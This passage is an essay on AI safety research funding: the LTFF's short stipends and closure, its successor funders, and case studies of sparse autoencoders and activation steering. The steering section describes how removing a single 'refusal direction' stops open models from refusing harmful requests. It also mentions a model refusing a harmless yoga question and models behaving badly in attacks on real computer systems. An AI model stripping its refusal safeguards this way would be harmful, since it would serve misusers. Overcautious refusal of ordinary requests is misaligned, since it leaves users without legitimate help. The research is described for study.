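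Supporters of long grants have accepted that one year at a time is reasonable for people early in their careers, who change direction often and need less security. The dispute is therefore mainly about established independent researchers. The LTFF moved partway toward longer grants for this group, with year-long stipends for people it knew and a few two-year grants. It paid Wentworth $180,000 for a year in September 2022 and $200,000 for another year in January 2024, though his theoretical agenda would take much longer than either grant.

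A fund with one month's money in the bank has to turn away other people immediately if it pays someone for several years at once. The stronger argument for long grants therefore supports finding established researchers a different funder, one with an endowment or a donor who can commit for years.

### No comparison by length

Nobody seems to have compared the results of LTFF stipends by length. The payout reports describe what came of a few grants, and some of these results are impressive for the money. Joshua Clymer used $1,500 of computing time to produce a published benchmark that tests whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models often did not. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlighted are unlikely to be typical.

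Simply comparing the results of year-long and six-month stipends would also be misleading. The year-long stipends went mainly to people the fund had already supported, who would probably have done better than newcomers on six-month stipends even if length made no difference.

The fund's changing threshold could support a better study of a related question, how receiving a grant affects applicants' later research and careers. Applications that scored between 2.5 and 2.9 would generally have succeeded in early 2023 and failed that autumn. If the two groups of applicants were otherwise alike, comparing them would show the effect of receiving a grant. The study would need the fund's private scores, and it would not show whether a longer grant would have done more.

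### Why the fund closed

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, gives several reasons and notes that his colleagues may not share all of them.

When the fund started in 2017, few other funders made grants for AI safety. Several now run large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. Parikh also doubts that more hours of evaluation are what the field most needs. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research to form deep views of their own, so they struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook. The LTFF had tried to avoid this by relying on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, but those people had other valuable things to do.

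The LTFF also faced a legal burden. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement for doing good as effectively as possible. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to politics took a disproportionate amount of staff time and created risks for the charity. Parikh found he had begun to limit what he would consider. So whatever the length of the grant, the choice of research problems depended partly on what the charity could comfortably fund.

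The managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought its record reflected their own judgement, and wanted the next team to earn its own reputation. They had about $3.7m left. Around three quarters was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the new Transformative AI Fund.

The closure made renewal even less certain for people living on stipends. A researcher who had gained the managers' trust over several grants might now have to persuade strangers. The LTFF eased the change by forwarding pending applications where it had permission, and both Parikh and Habryka planned to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons.

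### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day the closure became public. It started with about $1m and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh advises it. Grants will typically be under $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. The fund takes applications at any time, including from individuals. Its launch announcement gives no standard grant length.

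Its priorities differ from the LTFF's. EA Funds argues that the field has many programmes for finding and training people but too few organisations to employ them, so the new fund especially wants to help people start organisations. If it follows through, more of its money will go to founders and less to people spending six months learning the field. This could improve job security in the long run, because successful organisations can employ researchers. An independent theorist who doesn't want to found anything may find the fund less useful.

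The fund also relies on full-time staff. Parikh considers this a poor way to develop deep views but agrees that it helps in processing many small grants. EA Funds wants fast decisions because applicants who wait too long may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job. At launch it declined to promise a response time but said it would publish figures in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. No such figures seem to have appeared by early December. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, lists the fund but has not yet evaluated it.

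### Lightcone Commons

In Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects they would support, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how closely, or choose projects themselves. There is no shared fund, so when several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For example, if one donor is giving $10m and another $5m, and both want to pay a researcher $60,000, they contribute $40,000 and $20,000.

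On Lightcone Commons, no donor or evaluator can block another's grant, which goes further than the LTFF's preference for enthusiasts. Scores of 5, 0 and 0 average about 1.7, below every threshold the LTFF used from 2022. On Lightcone Commons, the evaluator who gave the 5 could still fund the project if any donor trusted that person enough. An odd proposal should therefore have a better chance, as long as the evaluators' tastes differ enough.

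Applying is easy. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the form has four required sections. Applicants can keep editing after they submit, so a researcher seeking a renewal could add a result that arrives after the deadline. One application also reaches many donors, which should reduce the damage if one leaves.

The fees may discourage evaluators from directing money to small stipends. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1m earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 people at $40,000 each, but judging 25 people takes far more work.

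Timing could be a bigger problem. The LTFF took applications continuously and had a median response time of 29 days in the period that *April 2023* covers. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months, and in its first, grants were due to be announced about two months after the deadline. If later rounds keep to that timetable, someone who just misses a deadline will wait about five months for an answer, nearly as long as a typical LTFF stipend lasted. For urgent cases, donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them pays a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the budget.

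The organisers expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m. The tentative list of donors included Jaan Tallinn, who offered Lightcone Commons $10m if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5m. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. A researcher who received six months of money in late October would run out in late April. On the same timetable, they would have to apply for more by late February, after four months of work.

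## Sparse autoencoders: independent researchers and a company on the same problem

Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham produced some of the best-known results of anyone on an LTFF stipend. They worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that help researchers see what a language model represents internally. Anthropic published a paper on the same method a month after they published theirs, and dozens of researchers then took up the method. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with it, and some teams turned to other methods.

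### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest way to interpret them would be to find out what makes each neuron's number large, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

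The leading explanation has been *superposition*. A model may need to represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. It could do this by using a pattern across many neurons for each feature and letting the patterns overlap, which causes little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, because it is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, that they can picture as an arrow.

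A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs as follows:

1. They ran a language model on ordinary text and recorded its activations at one layer. Call one such list *x*. In the smaller of their two main models, *x* has 512 numbers.
2. The autoencoder compares *x* with every direction in a "dictionary" of features, which in one of their main experiments had 1,024 entries. It computes *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where each row of *M* is one feature's direction, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result, *c*, gives the strength of each feature, and most strengths should be zero.
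3. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding up the results: *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*.
4. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible over millions of examples:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the features, multiplied by *α*, which the researchers choose. A higher *α* gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

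In an invented example, the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three feature directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text, and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. Both 3 × French + 4 × legal and 5 × recipes reproduce (3, 4) exactly. The strengths add up to 7 for French and legal text but 5 for recipes. With *α* = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using the recipes feature alone.

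The loss function takes no account of meaning. Researchers have to check afterwards whether the features correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Two papers a month apart

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023. They studied two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mostly looked at the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

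To measure how interpretable a feature was, they gave GPT-4 five fragments of text that strongly activated it and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other fragments, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was the feature's score. A feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one with a vague description about actions scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than single activations, random directions and the patterns found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers but had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

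They also tested whether the features affect what the model does. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the next word should be "Bob". They then ran a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob and copied feature strengths from that run into the original one. They needed to copy fewer features than components from a standard statistical method to make the original run's predictions match the second run's.

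However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the researchers substituted them for one layer's activations in Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step) rose from 25 to 40.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's online series on interpretability. The team studied a much simpler model in much more depth. A person rated samples of the model's neurons and features on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

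| | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Two public models with several layers | One-layer model |
| Main part studied | Residual stream | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Training examples for the autoencoder | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Main measure of interpretability | Predictions by a language model | Human ratings, with automated tests |
| Main finding | Features easier to interpret than alternatives, mainly in early layers | More than 4,000 features, far easier to interpret than neurons |

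The two papers partly replicated each other. The teams used different models and measures, but both found that the method produced more interpretable units than the models' own activations.

### What the stipends paid for

Smith, who published as Logan Riggs, received a total of $160,000 in six-month grants over two years. The LTFF describes one of these grants as funding for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and another, from October 2023, as funding for continuing work on sparse autoencoders. Smith therefore seems to have changed topic without losing funding. In Manso's model, that freedom makes an untested approach worth trying.

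Cunningham's grant was for $35,923. The LTFF lists it under October 2023, a month after the paper came out, but the description still refers to a draft as future work, so the grant was probably recorded late. Aidan Ewart, a co-author, received $7,929 that month for six months of part-time interpretability research.

The independent researchers were much less isolated than the term suggests. The stipends paid for their time, and most of their other support came from elsewhere. Cunningham took part in MATS, and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The project grew out of a forum report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues. Sharkey, who worked at Apollo Research, became a co-author. EleutherAI, an open research group, provided computing power donated by a cloud company, and OpenAI donated access to the models that scored the features.

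In the fund's 2023–24 payout report, Linch Zhang and colleagues ranked the independent work and Anthropic's together among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher who saw a private draft strongly objected, arguing that Anthropic's paper, unlike the independent one, gave other researchers enough evidence to build on the method. Zhang, the report's main author, found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge it. When a reader raised a possible conflict of interest, Zhang replied that the critic did not work at Anthropic.

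The critic has a point, because Cunningham and colleagues' method struggled with layers of neurons like the one Anthropic studied. Many of the features it learned in those layers never activated, sometimes leaving fewer working features than neurons. Anthropic overcame this problem with far more training data. But Anthropic's one-layer model was so simple that the results might not have carried over to other models, and Cunningham and colleagues had already shown the method working in models with several layers.

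The grants probably didn't bring the method to the field much sooner, since Anthropic would presumably have published in October anyway. They may have done more for the researchers' careers. Cunningham went on to co-author Anthropic's 2024 paper applying the method to one of its commercial models, and Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some other LTFF grantees who worked on sparse autoencoders. If so, the stipends partly funded training for company jobs.

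### The rush to improve the method

*Sparse Coding*, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked full time on the method in 2025. The estimate is rough because the editors spent only about two hours on each topic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, all but one finalized in 2024 or later. It mainly covers work on language, so the total number of studies is probably higher.

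Many researchers tried to fix a flaw in the loss function, whose penalty on strengths leads the autoencoder to set every feature's strength too low. In the recipe example, a strength of 4.95 gives a loss of 0.4975, slightly below the 0.5 for the correct strength of 5. OpenAI researchers removed the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Bart Bussmann and two colleagues allowed that number to vary between inputs, and a Google DeepMind team had the autoencoder learn a threshold for each feature.

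Bussmann had entered the field on a two-month LTFF stipend to test whether he was suited to it. He later led work on another version of the sparse autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. A funder could hardly have planned for this result, but it is a good example of what a very short grant can do.

Several groups released trained autoencoders, so newcomers could study features without training anything themselves. Others built benchmarks. One tests whether features respond differently to the two stories in a contrasting pair, and another tests whether researchers can use features to make a model answer in a chosen language.

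The improvements were hard to interpret because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the known features, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. With a real model, researchers could not see directly that they had chosen the wrong number.

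### Disappointing results

Some early criticism came from outside the companies. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a language model much worse. He estimated that the altered model typically performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on the method reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the method, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate a sparse autoencoder, but guessed that the method could be useful despite its errors.

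Nanda's team then tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In 2025 the team published a post of negative results and announced that it would give the method lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Attempts to use features to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly.

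They blamed some of the lost time on their choice of measure. For much of 2024, they had tried to make reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active features, but they could improve this score without knowing what the improvement would allow anyone to do. They had taken up the method because it might give an interpretable account of any activation, but in the first six months after Anthropic's paper they learned little about whether it could.

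Lamsiyah and colleagues describe further problems:

- One feature can absorb part of another. A feature for words that begin with S might stay silent on "snake" because a more specific snake feature has taken over, so an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing.
- Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, sometimes got similar interpretability scores to those trained on real models. This casts doubt on the kind of automated score that Cunningham and colleagues used.
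- Changing a feature can alter an answer by a route that the model does not normally use. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the feature explains the model's ordinary behaviour.
- In the benchmark on choosing a model's language, a simpler method that works directly on activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for one using sparse autoencoders. The comparison used different layers for the two methods, so the features may not be responsible for the whole gap.

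Supporters could point to tasks where the investigator does not know what to look for. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025), sparse autoencoders were among the most effective tools in a test of ways to find hidden objectives in AI systems. A simple classifier needs examples of the target, whereas a sparse autoencoder provides a dictionary of features to browse. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a simple classifier or a direct edit of the activations when the target is known, and see more promise for sparse autoencoders in exploring a model without a fixed target. Nanda and colleagues still found the method useful for discovery.

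### Where the method stands at the end of 2026

Anthropic kept developing the method after DeepMind moved away from it. In the June *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and presented a version designed for whole conversation turns. By October the company was also working on alternatives. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

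On 3 December Anthropic announced a wider change in its interpretability team's priorities. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, which made sparse autoencoders so attractive, but it no longer puts this aim first. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and the company needs to find out why some of them have behaved badly, including in attacks on real computer systems. Sparse autoencoders could still help with such investigations.

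Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have challenged the original reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who helped discover the example that popularised superposition, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts began with one function and added closely related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron responses had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the detailed case for studying neurons directly.

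testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Cammarata himself calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers spent several years untangling representations that were mostly not tangled.

### Did short grants cause crowding?

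*Crowding* here means that more people work on an approach than would give the field its best chance of success. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who compete for credit may divide their work better than scientists who all follow the most promising approach.

In an invented example based on his idea, six researchers choose between approaches A and B. There is a 60% chance that A can work, a 30% chance that B can, and a 10% chance that neither can. Each person on a workable approach has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. With *n* people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Since at most one approach can work, the field's overall chance of success is the sum of these two probabilities. People on the successful approach share the credit equally.

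| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.098 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If all six people are on A, one can gain by moving to B, because their expected credit rises from 0.098 to 0.150. A second person who moved would see their expected credit fall from 0.116 to 0.113, so nobody follows. Competition for credit therefore leaves five people on A and one on B, which is much better than all six on A but not the best split.

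Short grants can undo this split of five and one. Suppose A produces results within six months but B takes 18. Someone on six-month grants would need two renewals to finish B. With an 80% chance at each, they would get both only 64% of the time, so working alone on B would bring an expected credit of 0.096, just below the 0.098 from joining A. All six would then choose A, and the chance of success would fall from 0.73 to 0.59. An 18-month grant would restore the split. To raise the chance of success to 0.79, a funder would have to pay a second person specifically to work on B.

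Sparse autoencoders had much in common with approach A. Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour on a single graphics card, and they published their code. A newcomer could make a small change, improve the reconstruction score and report the result when applying to renew a grant. This research would therefore have suited people on short grants even if a slower approach had been more valuable.

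But work on sparse autoencoders also attracted people with secure jobs, because it was easy to start and had a clear score. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did not depend on six-month stipends, yet it spent much of 2024 trying to improve its results on a measure, which it later regretted. At least five of the nine researchers whom Shallow Review names as examples had worked on the method at OpenAI or Anthropic.

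The LTFF's grants were also too small to account for the rush. Only two grants in its 2023–24 lists mention sparse autoencoders or sparse coding, the ones to Smith and Cunningham that October, totaling $75,923, less than a year's funding at Smith's rate. Some grantees with vaguer plans may have worked on the method too, but all 28 interpretability stipends in those lists add up to about 14 years of work, far less than the 50 to 100 people Shallow Review counted in 2025. The LTFF therefore probably didn't cause the rush, though short grants still could have, since other funders and fellowships also paid for short projects.

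Companies probably had more influence. Anthropic's paper drew attention to the method, and the company's hiring suggested that learning the method could lead to a job. Mentors also steered newcomers, and three of the LTFF's grants from this period mention supervision by Nanda or his list of open problems. One critic who replied to Nanda and colleagues blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who pioneered this kind of interpretability. Longer stipends would not have changed these influences.

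Researchers with secure salaries don't always stick with long-term work either. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved from ambitious long-term programmes towards research with nearer benefits. Rapid progress in AI was one reason for both teams, though Nanda and colleagues thought the strongest argument for their new approach was that it seemed likely to have more impact. Another commenter on their post objected that such planning discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific breakthroughs. People on six-month stipends face that pressure too, and they also have to renew their funding.

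The LTFF seems to have partly followed the advice in the example by funding other approaches. Its interpretability grants also covered attention mechanisms, the modular structure of networks and a mathematical theory of learning, and by 2024 it had raised its standard for funding the most popular kind of work. It gave one of its four-month stipends for studying modularity to Bushnaq, who became one of the early critics of sparse autoencoders.

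## Activation steering: from forum posts to tested results

Alex Turner led the work that made *activation steering* popular. The LTFF supported him even though most of his research directions didn't excite Habryka. Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations as it runs, with no further training. Turner's team published its first results as forum posts in 2023, before anyone knew how reliable the method was. Other researchers have since tested it on many more models and behaviours, so it is a good case for studying who checks quick results from grant-funded work, and how soon.

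### How steering works

Suppose a model's activations at one layer are only two numbers. The prompt "Love" produces (6, 1) and the prompt "Hate" produces (2, 3). Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" gives (4, −2), which researchers call a steering vector. The prompt "I hate you because" produces (1, 5) at the same layer. The researcher adds the steering vector to get (5, 3), and the later layers continue from there as if the model had computed those numbers. For a stronger effect, the researcher can add the vector twice, which gives (9, 1).

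In general, if *h* is the list of activations for the user's prompt, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the lists for the two contrasting prompts, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

where *c* sets the strength.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 1,600 activations for each word or part of a word. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model called the other person disgusting, while the steered model wrote a declaration of love. The team disclosed that it had picked this example from 30 attempts, and that in an hour of trying it had found no vector that made the model write in French. In a more systematic test, adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned them from about 2% to over 90%.

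The method suited people with little time or computing power, because it needs only two prompts and a few runs of the model. The results also suggested that GPT-2-XL represents some concepts as directions, because it gave coherent answers even though nobody had trained it to handle added activations.

Earlier researchers had already found steering vectors through slower optimisation, and another team independently developed a similar method that needed dozens of examples. As with sparse autoencoders, the field would probably have developed the method fairly soon without the LTFF's money.

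### A second grant for the papers

Turner's team first steered a small network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identifies 11 parts of the network that track the cheese's location and shows that changing them can partly redirect the mouse. The team posted its language model results on 13 May 2023. That post has 97 comments, according to *Activation Engineering*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts on the subject.

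The LTFF helped pay for both projects, and another fund, Lightspeed Grants, also supported the maze work (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023). After the main results were on the forum, the LTFF made a separate grant of $40,000 to two members of the team, Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, to turn the posts into academic papers with the help of outside writers.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund's managers hoped academic papers would draw more mainstream machine learning researchers into alignment. The managers also saw the grant as a test of whether outside writers could reliably turn good posts into papers, so that senior alignment researchers would not have to spend time on academic conventions. They worried most that better steering could make AI products more profitable and so speed up the development of more capable systems. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

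The median six-month stipend in the fund's lists was also $40,000, so writing up two finished pieces of research cost as much as supporting another researcher for half a year. Gavin Leech joined the language model paper as a technical writer and records 190 hours of work on it in *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, his page about the paper. That is nearly five weeks of full-time work, or almost a fifth of the time a six-month stipend covers.

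The team released the language model paper as a preprint in August 2023, three months after the forum post, and the maze paper as a preprint in October. When Zhang and colleagues reported on the grant in 2024, they thought no conference or journal had published either paper, and none seems to have done so since. The team submitted the maze paper to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. They prepared the language model paper for ICLR 2025, but Leech still lists it as a preprint.

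In the October 2024 version of the language model paper, Turner and colleagues still claimed that steering was better than any existing method at reducing toxic language and at turning negative film reviews positive. They dropped both claims in the ICLR 2025 version after comparing steering with stronger alternatives on a newer model.

| Task | Unsteered model | Steering | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
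| Toxicity after prompts from the web (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity after posts from an abusive message board (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Negative film reviews that the model turned positive | 20% | 35% | 46% |
| Positive film reviews that the model turned negative | 21% | 40% | 47% |

Steering also made the writing less fluent. On the message board posts, perplexity rose from 19 to 48, while the best method left it almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods had since come out and standardised tests had exposed weaknesses. They were revising the paper for a conference, so peer review may also have pushed them to run those tests.

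### What forum readers noticed

Readers of the original post had asked for this kind of comparison long before. One commenter, who had published machine learning papers, asked how steering compared with an existing method that adds and subtracts changes to a model's weights, and whether steering's greater efficiency came with worse performance. He said academic reviewers would probably demand such tests. Another experienced researcher wrote that the post adapted well-explored ideas, many from work on images, and that calling the method a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers who did not know that literature.

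Turner disputed some of this, pointing out that the post cited 14 related papers, some in footnotes that the first critic had missed. But he reorganised the section on earlier work, added a paragraph about the competing method, and told the second critic that the comment would probably improve both the post and the upcoming paper.

One enthusiast had called the work "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", but by 25 May, 12 days after the post, ranked another technique above it.

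The critics identified a real gap faster than journal review could have. But they were commenting in their spare time, and it takes experiments to establish how well a method works. The comparisons in the table came about a year and a half after the post, and they still did not include the weight-editing method that the first critic had asked about.

One of the critics thought that most people with the expertise to make such points had given up on the forum or judged it not worth their time. A moderator suggested treating a forum post as a journal submission and the comments as its peer review, but admitted that the site lacked a good way to mark work as finished. The site's review of its best posts came closest to doing this. Someone who finds a post through a search may therefore have trouble telling whether its claims survived criticism.

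### One direction behind refusals

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues including Turner, soon built on the method by averaging the difference over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. Averaging should cancel out quirks of particular prompts, such as the different spellings of "Love" and "Hate". The paper appeared at a leading language research conference in 2024, a year after Rimsky posted early results on the forum.

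In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used a similar average to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful test requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

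The effect was weaker in the Llama 2 models when they ran with the developer's standard instructions, which restored much of the protection. But anyone running an open model can leave those instructions out, so the result exposed a serious weakness in how developers train such models to be safe. It also gave people who want to misuse the models a cheap technique, a risk that funders of this kind of research have to accept.

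Small grants helped here. The LTFF gave Oscar Obeso, whom it lists as Oscar Balcells, $40,356 for four months of research on refusal. It dated the grant April 2024, two months before the preprint, so the work had probably already begun. Arditi described himself as independent, while his collaborators included researchers at universities and Anthropic. The paper appeared that December at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. A four-month stipend can contribute to a formally published result, at least when the recipient has experienced collaborators.

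Later studies support the finding in a weaker form. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after someone has stopped it from refusing.

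*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind has its own direction, and safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more or less often overall. So one direction is enough to control refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found, but it does not fully describe how refusal works.

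### How reliable steering is

An average can make steering look more dependable than it is. Suppose a vector shifts the answers to six of ten inputs by 3 points in the intended direction and the other four by 2 points in the wrong direction. The average effect is (6 × 3 − 4 × 2) / 10 = +1, which looks like a modest success even though the vector made 40% of the answers worse.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in 40 datasets, most of which test a trait or attitude through questions with two possible answers. They used Rimsky and colleagues' version of the method on two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait,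 and fitted a line through the results. The line slopes upward if steering works for that question and downward if it backfires.

Every dataset contained some questions on which steering backfired, and in several it backfired on nearly half. This was partly due to a superficial feature, the answer's label. Steering worked better when the intended answer was labelled B in a test of whether the model accepts correction, and when it was labelled A in a test of self-awareness. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so better-balanced data would not solve the problem.

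They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though less well on average. The vectors carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do. The same traits tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the trait, or on the data used to represent it, than on the model.

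Several later studies reached similar conclusions:

- Braun et al. (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the example prompts. All of them worked on average and all often backfired, with no clear winner. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions, which gives researchers a way to predict failures.
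- Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found steering reliable only in situations like those that produced the vector. More than about 80 examples added little. Larger models suffered less damage to their general performance.
- *Steering off Course* (2025) tested related steering methods on a wide range of models. Many showed no improvement and some got worse.

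*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, continues the search for causes, so researchers have not yet solved the problem.

A reliable steering vector has little practical use if a written instruction gets the same result. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering methods with simpler alternatives and found that written instructions worked best, followed by further training. Steering had beaten instructions in Turner and colleagues' tests with film reviews, so the ranking depends on the task and on how good the instructions are. *AxBench* is the better guide to practice because it compares many more methods. It also found that simple differences between average activations were among the best ways to detect whether a concept was present in a model's activations. Steering research may therefore contribute more to monitoring models than to controlling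 them.

### Who did the checking

Seven researchers at University College London and the nonprofit FAR.AI wrote the 2024 reliability study, and one also had a post at a Greek research centre. None of them appears by name in the LTFF's lists for 2023–24. It is not clear from their affiliations which grants paid for the study, but they had institutions, colleagues and supervisors that most people on stipends lack. The study appeared as a preprint 14 months after Turner's forum post and at NeurIPS five months later.

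The grant in the LTFF's lists that comes closest to funding such a check is $40,000 to Joseph Kwon in April 2024. It covered six months of work on the limitations of *representation engineering*, the wider family of methods that includes steering. A study like Tan and colleagues' would fit such a grant well.

University researchers also did much of the consolidation. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, surveyed the whole family of methods. The journal accepts papers at any time and judges them mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, so it suits replications and researchers whose grants end between conference deadlines. Daniel Tan, who co-led the reliability study, and David Krueger, who had studied why safety researchers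 avoid academic venues, co-wrote the survey with Wehner, Abdelnabi and others.

Activation steering spread before formal publication, with Rimsky et al., Arditi et al., and Tan et al. all building on Turner's preprint. But these groups put their own work through peer review, and most of what is now known about the method's limits comes from papers like theirs.

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment results other people have replicated, and the history of steering shows why a count would be hard to interpret. Few of these studies repeated an earlier experiment exactly. Most tried the method on new models or behaviours, which is more useful for judging whether the method works but less useful for checking the original result.

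### What AI agents change

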